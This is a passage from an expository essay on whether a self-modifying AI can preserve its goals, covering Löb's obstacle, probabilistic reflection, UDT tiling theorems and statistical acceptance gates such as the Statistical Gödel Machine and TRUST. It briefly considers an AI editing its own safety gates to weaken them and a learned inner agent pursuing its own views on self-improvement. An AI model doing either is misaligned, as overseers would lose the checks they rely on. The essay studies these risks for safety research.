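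Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from that requirement, and that the obstacle did not depend on whether safety is decidable for every program. Steinhardt trusted the first AI because it would accept only changes with a proof of safety, and any change with such a proof is safe. But he dismissed the same reasoning as naive when the AI applied it to its own successor, where Löb's theorem blocks it.

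According to Fallenstein, ordinary program analysis deals with details, such as showing that a loop must end because a variable gets smaller on each pass. The makers of a self-improving AI would instead need to show that the program they are creating will reason correctly about the program it creates. That program might go out, learn how the world works and build new machines from whatever it found there.

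Steinhardt then said his real objection was that the argument was too abstract. He wanted concrete examples, and all the ones he could think of from his own work supported the opposite conclusion. Fallenstein could offer toy models, in which an AI has an exact logical description of its surroundings and still cannot approve its successor. But Fallenstein couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AI with this problem, because nobody could yet describe any real self-rewriting AI.

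To find out where they disagreed, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes, checking each one with careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with very different values (or stop working), or to realise that it could not be confident enough and give up on making so many changes. His prediction depends on the argument that small chances of error add up. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he expected some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning to be safe enough and not subject to Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and saw no reason why AI researchers would find it by accident.

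Steinhardt was right that MIRI had shown the obstacle only in toy models, but the lack of real cases is weak evidence against it. Self-editing programs mostly accept a change because it did well when they ran it, so they never attempt the step that Löb's theorem blocks. The obstacle would appear only in an AI that met Yudkowsky's demand for proof. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked on the problem with MIRI, thought MIRI had overstated the importance of his own result. But he said that no known formal system could capture the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People seem to think this way all the time, so there was still something to understand.

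### When beliefs are only probable

The proof-based scheme does not carry over to the agents that Yudkowsky wanted to build, which would have uncertain beliefs about the world. Logic is monotonic, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If T proves that an action is good, it still proves this after the agent learns new facts.

New evidence can overturn a probable conclusion. Suppose half of all proposed rewrites are safe, and that a safe rewrite passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time, while an unsafe one passes 10 per cent of the time. A rewrite that passes is 91 per cent likely to be safe. If it then fails a second, independent test with the same pass rates, that probability drops to about 10 per cent.

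This is a problem for a design in which one part of the AI suggests changes and another checks them. A valid proof is just as good when an enemy supplies it, but an enemy who supplies evidence can report only the tests that a rewrite passed. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky gave non-monotonicity as the reason this division of labour fails for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the expected value of an action's results.

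A parent has the same problem with its successor. The parent can in principle rely on the successor's proof that an action is good, whatever else the parent knows. But if the successor only thinks the action is probably good, the parent may know something that would change that conclusion, so it needs a reason to expect the successor's judgement to be at least as good as its own.

Christiano's result, from the spring of 2013, was an early step towards such a reason. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. Christiano asked whether a theory could instead contain an accurate description of its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the principle he used:

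If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1

Here P(φ) is the probability the agent assigns to φ, and P(‘φ’) is the agent's own name for that probability. The agent is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of exact.

That small gap in precision avoids a contradiction. The sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" is true if you give it 29 per cent and false if you give it exactly 30 per cent. Christiano's agent gives it almost exactly 30 per cent. It thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that its probability is very slightly below 0.3 and about a 70 per cent chance that it is very slightly above. It is quite sure that the probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

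Christiano and three colleagues spent a week at a MIRI workshop proving that one version of the principle after another could not work. They found this version the day after the workshop was supposed to end. Their proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. Yudkowsky also warned that they hadn't yet shown how a self-modifying agent would use the principle.

One reader soon found an example in which an agent can know its own probabilities accurately and still make a bad decision. Let G be the sentence "I give G a probability below 10 per cent". The agent gives G a probability of 10 per cent. It can take option A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or option B, which pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take A. But if it is already certain that it will take B, the principle puts almost no limit on what it should expect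 if it took A. It can believe that G would probably be true in that case, and choose B for that reason.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows another limit. Christiano's principle describes the agent from outside, but the agent itself can't assign a probability above zero to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey a version of the principle stated in its own language. The researchers had hoped that an agent could start with a little confidence in itself and build it up, but this isn't possible when its initial confidence is zero.

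### Löb's theorem without certainty

Reasoning with probabilities does remove the original obstacle. In 2013, the researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025, *Understanding Trust*). If it did, an agent certain of "if I give φ a probability of at least p, then φ is true" would also have to be certain of φ.

A sentence that refers to itself shows how the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem can fail. Let H be "I give this sentence a probability of at least 50 per cent". If the agent gives H at least 50 per cent, then H is true by definition, so the theorem would force the agent to be certain of H. But the agent can consistently give H a probability of zero, in which case H is false and the agent is right to reject it. By contrast, Löb's theorem implies that T does prove the corresponding sentence about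 proof, "T proves this sentence".

Step 2 of Löb's proof relies on a theory's ability to verify any proof it has. The step fails for an agent that obeys Christiano's principle, because the agent can't always tell which side of a threshold its own probability falls on. This slight uncertainty about itself lets the agent escape the theorem, and is much easier to accept than a belief that set theory is inconsistent. Armstrong only removed a barrier, however, and did not show that any probabilistic agent would in fact trust its successor.

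Self-trust also requires an agent to be uncertain about mathematics, because a successor will work out things that its parent hasn't. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because any statement that follows from something certain must have probability 1, even if nobody has found the proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. For example, if it has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the digit is a 7.

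"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities an algorithm assigns to statements as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent is a price of 50 cents. Traders look for patterns in the prices that they can exploit. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader that uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If the prices were wrong in the same detectable way indefinitely, some trader could make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making such errors.

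A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, if it found out that it would later assign a statement a probability of 90 per cent, it would assign about 90 per cent now. This is close to the trust a parent needs to have in a successor that will think for longer, at least if the successor reasons in the same way. A theory that included the same trust in all its own proofs would be inconsistent.

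But the guarantee covers beliefs, not actions, and Garrabrant and colleagues said their algorithm isn't meant for making decisions. The algorithm also uses computing power very inefficiently. Most importantly for Yudkowsky's argument, its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and its early beliefs can be almost anything. An AI that must keep its goal through every rewrite, including the first, can't wait for its self-trust to become justified.

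### Tiling for agents that maximise expected value

Few people were still working on tiling by the time of the 2025 paper. Abram Demski, its first author, wrote while recruiting collaborators that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was continuing it. He had lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious.

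Demski and colleagues studied agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how an agent's decision theory can give it a reason to modify itself. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Under most decision theories, however, you would keep the $10 after seeing heads. An agent that follows one of those theories and expects to meet Omega would therefore want to rewrite itself in advance so that it pays. A UDT agent would pay anyway, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

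In the formal model, a policy is a complete list of responses, one for each thing the agent might observe. Some responses are self-modifications, which replace other entries in the list. Every self-modification has a look-alike that appears the same from outside but leaves the list unchanged, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. For any policy π, the effective policy eff(π) produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

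UDT 1.1, Dai's second version, chooses the whole policy at once. It picks the π that maximizes E(u | I follow π), where u is utility and E is the expected value according to the agent's original beliefs. Its tiling theorem needs one assumption, which Demski and colleagues call policy fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. For example, expected utility may depend on whether the agent walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++ or Python.

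The proof takes three lines:

1. Take any policy π that includes self-modification.
2. By fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility.
3. Since eff(π) includes no self-modification, the agent can always do equally well without it, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues called this result "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 makes a single choice among all possible policies, so the agent has no later decisions to trust or distrust. With ten possible responses to each of 1,000 observations, it would have to compare 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. A real agent has to think further when it meets a new situation, and the Vingean principle is about trusting that later thinking.

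### One response at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, is more realistic because it chooses a response only to what it has just observed. But it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose you offer an agent a red and a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn and offer the buttons again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green 10(1 − q). It will choose red whenever q is above two thirds, even though choosing green both times would be better. Such an agent may have good reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

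A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first assumed policy fairness. They also assumed that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each of that policy's individual responses to be at least as good too. They rejected this approach as an explanation of trust because it more or less assumes that the agent considers its own decisions good.

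Their main theorem uses five other assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modification changes exactly one response. That response can't be the self-modification itself, and the new response can't be another self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modification is worth exactly as much as its look-alike would be if the agent already had the new response.
- Faith in joint argmax: suppose the agent leaves one of two responses to a calculation of the best pair. It expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it could name now. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
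- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the best response to one observation, chosen separately, is the same as the one it would get by choosing responses to both observations together.
- Knowledge of decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know what it will choose.

Suppose the agent considers a self-modification that would fix a later response in advance. Fine-grained fairness implies that this modification is worth no more than the best pair of present and later responses. Faith in joint argmax means that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later response to a calculation of the best pair. Action coordination means that the agent's usual rule would give the same later response as that calculation. The agent knows it will use that rule anyway, so it gains nothing by fixing the response now.

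This agent reasons about its later decisions without predicting them, which is an advance on the result for UDT 1.1. But Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with faith in joint argmax. The agent doesn't have to know its future choice, but it must know exactly how good the choice will be, or overestimate it. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and called it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

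They also considered the limits on self-modification severe. They thought some limit would remain even with better theorems, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good. At any moment, most of the change's consequences are still to come.

The theorems have two further weaknesses as an answer to Yudkowsky. First, they rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself. Second, they describe an agent that has no need to improve, because a policy in the model is just a list of responses and nothing limits the agent's ability to find the best one. A seed AI would want to rewrite itself because its present code is slow and makes mistakes. It would have to accept changes that improve its reasoning and reject changes to its goal, and the theorems don't yet cover this choice.

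Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction to describe agents with limited computing power. The main difficulty is that UDT judges every action by the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are nearly arbitrary. The agent would have to use what it had learned by thinking, but still keep the commitments that make UDT stable. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and Omega shows you some practice flips. If Omega's prediction depends on what you would do after seeing those particular flips, you should use them, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. Nobody has worked out how an agent could tell these two cases apart for things it learns by calculation.

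### Learning to trust

A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the troublesome assumption with a weaker one. The agent's faith in its later choice can now be slightly misplaced, so that it may lose up to ε by leaving the choice to its later self. The paper shows that, if the other assumptions hold, the agent can see an advantage of at most ε in modifying itself.

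The next step is to let the agent learn, so that the error shrinks. The paper uses a kind of agent that considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a certain reward. The agent tests the promising ones and stops relying on those that don't deliver. If εₜ is the error in round t, the paper proves that under its conditions

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)/T → 0

as the number of rounds T increases. The agent no longer needs to know the value of its future choices in advance, because it learns from experience how good they tend to be.

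An agent's average error per round can go to zero even if it makes infinitely many errors. Suppose it makes an error of size 1 only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes 1,000 errors in the first million rounds and a million in the first trillion, so its average error falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. That is enough for an agent that only needs a good average reward, but not for an AI that could permanently lose its goal through one bad rewrite.

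The result also needs further conditions, which differ between versions. In one version, what the agent does in one situation must give no information about what it does in another, and one response must be best regardless of what it does elsewhere. Another version drops the first requirement, but the agent may then settle for a policy that isn't the best available.

The last version needs no such assumptions, but the agent has to try every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It never has to try a self-modification, because fairness lets it learn the value of one from the look-alike. But ordinary actions can also be irreversible, and an AI can't safely learn the value of starting a war by starting one. The proof also assumes that the average reward for each combination stays the same over time. A powerful AI would change the world it was learning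 about, which is the kind of context change that worried Yudkowsky.

Finally, each self-modification changes only one response, and the agent keeps the same system of beliefs. The paper leaves open what happens when the successor has its own system. The proof that the agent trusts itself compares the two options using a single set of probabilities, and a separate successor would add a second set. Fallenstein's millionth AI, whose design principles the first one doesn't understand, is a much harder case.

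### Keeping the top level fixed

An AI could avoid some of these difficulties by never replacing the part that judges changes. One reader of the 2013 tiling paper suggested an AI with a fixed algorithm for thinking, a fixed algorithm for making decisions that included its goal, and a changeable store of beliefs. If this AI decided to overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of π, it would be unable to do so. A reader of Demski's research plans later made the similar suggestion that researchers could assume a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, as long as it was general enough to let the AI become very powerful.

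This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the AI never has to prove that its own proof-checker is reliable. Its makers can have reasons other than a proof in T to believe that T is sound. If they are right, every change the checker accepts has the property proved of it. The AI can't improve its basic logic, but this may not limit it much, since mathematicians have done a great deal with one set of axioms.

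The reader who proposed the fixed algorithms saw two problems. First, the goal makes sense only in terms of the AI's beliefs, which can change. If the goal mentions human beings, for example, a change in what the AI counts as human will change what it does. Second, code too rigid to damage itself may also be too rigid to become very intelligent.

Demski had a different worry, that if nobody understands how a learning system works, its makers can't rule out that it will learn an inner agent with its own opinions about self-improvement. A fixed training algorithm doesn't prevent this, because the inner agent would be part of what the system has learned.

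A fixed top level also doesn't remove every need for self-trust. Even an AI that can't edit its code has to decide whether to gather more information, which is worthwhile only if it expects its later self to use the information well. A logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs may be enough for that. But an AI that can't edit itself might still be able to write a new AI on another computer. If its top level forbids this, it gives up one way of becoming more capable. If its top level allows this only with a proof that the new AI's actions will be good, and the new AI also acts on proofs in T, the original AI has to infer Good(b) from □Good(b), the same step that Löb's theorem blocks.

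## Can statistical tests make self-modification safe enough?

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that must prove its successor's actions will be good. An agent that tested its successor and accepted a small chance of being wrong would not need that proof. In his 2013 announcement of the tiling paper, Yudkowsky rejected statistical testing for any change that could corrupt an AI's goals, including changes to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets them. An example of such testing is measuring an evolutionary algorithm's average score on a set of problems.

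Jacob Steinhardt replied that many statistical methods produce what are essentially proofs, for example that the probability of a failure is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could establish that without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Steinhardt said it depended on the guarantee. He could use far fewer samples to show, with that much confidence, that two averages differ by at most 0.01, as long as the samples did not depend too much on one another.

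Yudkowsky then said that if statistics could give him, from true assumptions, a conditionally independent failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per self-modification, "I'll take it and not be picky about the source". He expected the assumptions to be the hard part. He was conceding that proof was not required if something else could make the failure probability that small.

### What a million tests can establish

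Both men had the mathematics right, but they were attaching the tiny probability to different things. Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1, the tests are independent, μ is the true average score and m is the average over n tests. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With ε = 0.01, n has to be about 1.2 million to bring the right side down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Steinhardt remarked that he could easily turn the 100 into a 400, which would take about 4.6 million tests. A few million tests are enough because the chance of error falls exponentially as n grows.

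However, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is the chance that the estimated average is off by 0.01 or more, not the chance that the AI fails. A program that works perfectly except for one catastrophe in every thousand runs has an average score of 0.999, and an estimate with a margin of 0.01 can't distinguish that from 1.

The makers can put an upper bound on the failure rate itself by counting failures in tests. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3/n, so after a million tests without a failure, the makers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. If every rewrite carried that risk, a billion rewrites would include about 3,000 failures. A bound of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ tests without a failure, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

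Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions where each trial has a known, large chance of revealing a flaw. Some tests for prime numbers work this way. In one, a number that isn't prime has at least a 50% chance of failing each randomly chosen trial, so its probability of passing 333 trials in a row is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The tester makes the random choices, so the result doesn't depend on assumptions about the outside world. But nobody knows of a test that a corrupted goal must fail at least half the time.

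Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was treating the problem as if it had no structure. Without structure, nobody could prove anything about it either, and if it has enough structure for proofs about self-modification, statisticians might be able to exploit it too. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes work on this idea for neural networks. The aim is a "heuristic estimator", a program that estimates a quantity from arguments about how a system works. One proposed use is estimating very low probabilities.

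For example, sampling could never settle whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, produces an output of all zeros. But if we treat the outputs as independent and give each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Because this figure relies on assuming independence, it is an estimate and not a guaranteed limit.

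Yudkowsky said he understood only one method, which combined measurement with proof. Engineers would start from transistors with low failure rates and prove that the program still works if any single instruction fails. If a run has 10¹⁰ instructions and each fails with probability 10⁻²⁰, the chance of at least one error is about 10⁻¹⁰, but the chance of two independent errors is about 5 × 10⁻²¹.

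### When conditions change

Hoeffding's inequality and the count of clean tests both assume that the cases an AI will meet come from the same source as the cases in its tests. Let d be the most by which the probability of any event can differ between testing and use. Then

- the average score in use is within d of the average in testing;
- the failure rate in use is at most the failure rate in testing plus d.

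If one case in a thousand is of a kind that never came up in testing, d is 0.001. The margin on the average score grows from 0.01 to 0.011, which hardly matters. But the limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to about 1 in a thousand, and no number of additional tests of the same kind will bring it below that. Yudkowsky said a limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would require the tests to match real conditions "down to the 100th decimal place".

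A large change makes both guarantees nearly useless. An AI that has become much more capable may spend most of its time in situations that no earlier version could have reached. In that case d is close to 1, and even a million old tests provide almost no information about its average score or its failure rate.

Steinhardt pointed out that some statistical tests don't require independent samples from a fixed source. These tests can handle cases that depend on earlier ones, but they still need some link between the cases already seen and future cases. Gumbau Mezquita constructed a series of programs for which this link is missing. The set of tests grows with every new version, and every version passes all of its tests but fails just beyond them. He claimed only that a perfect record at every stage doesn't logically rule out such failures, not that they were likely to happen by accident.

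### Risks that balance out

Steinhardt suggested another approach, based on martingales, for an AI that changes itself a billion times. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The AI would be designed so that every step towards failure was balanced in probability by a step away from it. The total chance of failure could then stay low for an extremely long time, even if every step involved some randomness.

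Wei Dai asked what quantity he had in mind, and Benja Fallenstein supplied an example. You lead an intergalactic civilisation that wants to survive for ever. Let Xₜ be the share of the universe's resources you control at time t, from 0 to 1. If it ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose you find a strategy under which your share never falls in expectation:

E(Xₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t) ≥ Xₜ

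The chance of survival follows in three steps:

1. Applying the condition repeatedly gives E(Xₜ) ≥ X₀ for every t.
2. Xₜ is never more than 1, and it is 0 after ruin, so E(Xₜ) ≤ P(Xₜ > 0).
3. Therefore P(Xₜ > 0) ≥ X₀. Since ruin is permanent, the chance of never being ruined is also at least X₀.

So a civilisation that starts with 99 per cent of the resources has at least a 99 per cent chance of lasting for ever. For an AI, X would be a measure of quality that reaches 0 exactly when a catastrophe happens.

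Fallenstein called X a supermartingale, which Steinhardt corrected to submartingale, the term for a quantity that never falls in expectation. A supermartingale never rises in expectation, so X would be one only if 1 stood for failure and 0 for success.

The result is consistent with the argument that small risks add up, though it seems to contradict it. Suppose every rewrite carries the same probability p of ruin. To compensate, the average value of X among the surviving histories must be at least X₀/(1 − p)ⁿ after n rewrites. Since X can't exceed 1, the AI can't meet this requirement indefinitely. With X₀ = 0.9 and p at one in a billion, meeting it becomes impossible after about 105 million rewrites. An AI can therefore satisfy Fallenstein's condition forever only if its risk of ruin shrinks fast enough, which is what its makers originally wanted.

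Fallenstein saw this problem and said the proposal sounded mostly like another description of the task. As an extreme example, let Xₜ be the probability, given everything known at time t, that the goal will survive forever. This quantity satisfies the condition for every AI, good or bad, and the theorem shows only that the chance of survival is at least as high as itself. The makers need a quantity they can measure and a reason to believe it won't fall.

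Steinhardt replied that a new description can be valuable because it suggests designs. For instance, an AI might take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much. It could track a single number that combined the danger to humanity with its ignorance about the world and what people want, and act only when it did not expect that number to rise. This rule would give the AI a reason to ask questions before doing anything drastic, but it relies on the AI's probabilities being accurate, including those about what people want.

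Yudkowsky answered that he had no idea where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. If they came from ordinary testing, he said, "every context shift breaks the guarantee". Nobody in the exchange offered a measurable X for an AI's goals. Later work on self-modification did use martingales, but for the narrower task of weighing the evidence for a single change.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

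In October 2025, Wu and colleagues published a version of the Gödel machine that uses statistical tests instead of proofs. Their Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) has a proposer that suggests changes, a test harness that runs the current and proposed versions under matching conditions, and a gate that accepts or rejects the change. Each pair of runs gives a difference in score, positive if the proposed version did better.

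One of the gate's tests uses Hoeffding's inequality. If m is the average difference over n pairs, and each difference must lie between a and b, the gate accepts the change only when

m − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) > 0

Here δ is the chance of error that the makers will tolerate. A second test, based on the empirical Bernstein inequality, accounts for how much the results vary and can need fewer runs when they vary little.

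The default test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each pair of runs, where X is the difference scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. If the new version is no better than the old one, the money is a supermartingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the gate accepts the change once the money reaches 10 units. Checking the total after every pair doesn't weaken the guarantee, so the gate can stop early when the evidence is strong.

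The published betting procedure has a flaw. The gate carries its money over from one proposal to the next, but the proof works only if none of the earlier proposals was a real improvement. After a very good change, the gate may have so much money left that it accepts a bad one immediately. Resetting the money to 1 for each proposal would fix this, provided that each proposal also had its own limit on error.

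Setting such limits is the purpose of an error budget. The makers choose a total δ for the whole series and give round t a share δₜ. The chance of even one false acceptance is then at most the sum of the shares. For a series of B rounds, Wu and colleagues used

δₜ = δ/(t × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B

With ten rounds and a total budget of 10 per cent, the first round gets 3.4 per cent and the tenth gets 0.34 per cent. In another version, only proposals that pass a quick preliminary trial use any of the budget. If the number of rounds has no fixed limit, the shares must have a finite sum, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses δ/2ⁱ for step i.

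An error budget answers the argument about accumulating risks by capping their total, and the number of tests per change can grow surprisingly slowly. Suppose a change improves the average score by 0.01, with differences that can range from −1 to 1. At δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's test needs about 46,000 pairs of runs to accept it. If the makers divide the same 10 per cent equally among a billion changes, each gets 10⁻¹⁰, and the test needs about 460,000 pairs per change, only ten times as many. The division matters, however, because if change i gets δ/2ⁱ, the thousandth change alone needs about 14 million pairs.

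Steinhardt's confidence in statistics was therefore justified for average scores. But this gate makes an error only when it accepts a version whose true average is no better. If a change raises the average by 0.01 and also introduces a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, accepting it does not count as an error.

Wu and colleagues tried SGM on several standard tasks:

- In CIFAR-100, a program sorts small images into 100 categories. SGM considered ten rounds of changes to the training settings and accepted one, which raised accuracy from 56.05 to 61.56 per cent over 30 paired runs.
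- On ImageNet-100, another set of images, a short trial suggested that one change would add 2.9 percentage points. In a longer trial, accuracy fell from 76.65 to 72.62 per cent, and the gate rejected the change.
- In CartPole, where a program balances a pole, the existing version already scored 493.4 out of 500. Eight proposed changes averaged 447.7, and the gate rejected them all.
- In LunarLander, a noisy landing game, the gate accepted a change that raised the average score from −479.5 to 33.7 over 19 paired runs.

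The ImageNet result shows why such a gate is useful, since a program that relied on the short trial would have made itself worse. But these are modest tests of self-modification. The proposals were preset or random changes to training settings, and no program rewrote its own code. The total tolerance for error was 10 per cent in these trials, and 30 to 35 per cent in a further one on a mathematical optimisation problem. The guarantee also assumes that the paired differences are independent, come from one fixed source, and pass through an unchanging test harness. It covers accuracy and game scores under those conditions, and nobody tested whether a goal survived when conditions changed.

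### Limits on what an AI can become

An error budget limits mistakes about individual changes, but a series of changes can still make an AI so flexible that its test results become poor evidence of how it will perform on new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when this happens to a program that learns to predict from examples.

They used a standard definition of learnability. A set of models is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a model nearly as accurate as the best in the set, whatever source the examples come from. The set's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that its models can label "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For example, rules that label points "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it can label any single point either way. But they can't label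 the lower of two points "yes" and the higher "no", so their capacity is 1.

Wang and colleagues proved that the set of all models an AI could reach by modifying itself is learnable if and only if the set's capacity is finite. If the capacity is infinite, then for any number m of examples, there are 2m points that the models can label in every possible way. Suppose those points are labelled by tossing coins. An AI with m examples has seen the labels of at most half the points and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all the points wrong. Since this is true for any m, no number of examples is enough.

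In their illustration, a learner separates points on a line with a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases its utility. Each increase can look reasonable, but a polynomial of degree k can separate any k + 1 points in any way, so the guarantee fails if the degree can increase without limit. Limiting the capacity at each stage isn't enough either. A set of one model has capacity 0, but an AI that could move freely among all such sets could end up with any model.

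The AIs in this framework change themselves only after proving that the change will raise their utility. A valid proof can still do no good, because it concerns utility measured on the evidence the AI already has. Deductive self-modification therefore doesn't protect an AI's ability to learn unless the AI must also prove that the change preserves that ability.

The remedy is a rule with two gates. The AI may accept a change only if

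- its error on a separate set of validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ;
- its new models stay inside a fixed set with capacity at most K, which the makers chose before looking at the validation examples.

The margin ε is large enough that every model in the fixed set has a measured error within ε of its true error, so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. For n validation examples, ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n).

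In this rule, δ is the chance that the validation examples are unrepresentative. This risk is fixed when the makers collect the examples, so it is the same for ten changes or a thousand. Yudkowsky valued proof because its assumptions are a single source of error shared by all the changes. The two-gate rule has the same advantage without proving anything about individual changes.

But the rule cannot support a billion rewrites. Every accepted change must lower the validation error by at least 2ε, and that error can't fall below 0. If ε is 0.01, the rule can accept at most 50 changes. Accepting a billion would require an ε below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and therefore roughly 10¹⁸ validation examples or more, even for simple models. The rule also rejects a rewrite that only makes the AI faster, because the validation error doesn't fall.

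Wang and colleagues accepted that large neural networks often do well on new examples despite having far more capacity than such theorems seem to allow. Their result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of examples, and an AI without such a guarantee may still work. They also noted that an AI able to edit the gates might weaken them, so the gates would need outside protection or further gates. They did not claim to have solved this regress.

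The two gates certify low error on examples from the same source as before, so the network that learned to spot clouds instead of tanks could have passed both.

### Gates for language-model agents

In 2026, researchers began using statistical gates on agents built from language models. These agents edit their own prompts, memory and tools, while the underlying model stays the same. Gao, Qi and Cui compared several gates on question-answering and programming tasks in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026). They used three sets of tasks and two models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination.

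The simplest gate accepted any change that scored higher on the validation examples. *PACE* (2026) limits the chance of error in each decision but not over a whole run. The paper reports that a correction across rounds was tried, but was so cautious that it sometimes missed the only genuine improvement. Without such a correction, if each bad proposal has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of 30 will be.

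Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad. These are the averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | What it limits | Gain in score (points) | Accepted changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | nothing | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | chance of error in each decision | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM with Bernstein's test | chance of any error in the run | 0 | none accepted |
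| SGM with Hoeffding's test | chance of any error in the run | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | share of bad changes among those accepted | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two versions of SGM were the only gates that limited the chance of making even one mistake in a run, and they accepted just three changes across all their runs. With 200 validation examples, the evidence was hardly ever strong enough for them to accept a change. TRUST did much better because its guarantee was much weaker. Its settings allowed up to 30 per cent of accepted changes to be bad, and a change counted as bad only if it lowered the score by at least 10 points.

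The greedy gate's result is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's side. Nearly half the changes it accepted were useless or harmful, yet it gained almost as much as TRUST. Later improvements can make up for a lower score, because the tests still show which versions do better, but they might not repair a corrupted goal if the damaged AI no longer tries to correct it. For that kind of error, the share of bad changes is the wrong thing to limit, since even 2.8 per cent of a thousand accepted changes is 28. Wu and colleagues had limited the chance of any error because one harmful change can do permanent damage.

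The average score can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. *SAGE* (2026) therefore compares the old and new versions on each test item and penalises the new version for getting items wrong that the old one got right. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, showed that losses can still accumulate if each version is compared only with the one before. Suppose an agent has two kinds of task, and the gate accepts a change if neither score falls by more than 0.02 and the average rises by at least 0.005. A change can then lower one score by 0.02 and raise the other by 0.03. After 33 such changes, the first score has dropped by 0.66, although the average rose each time.

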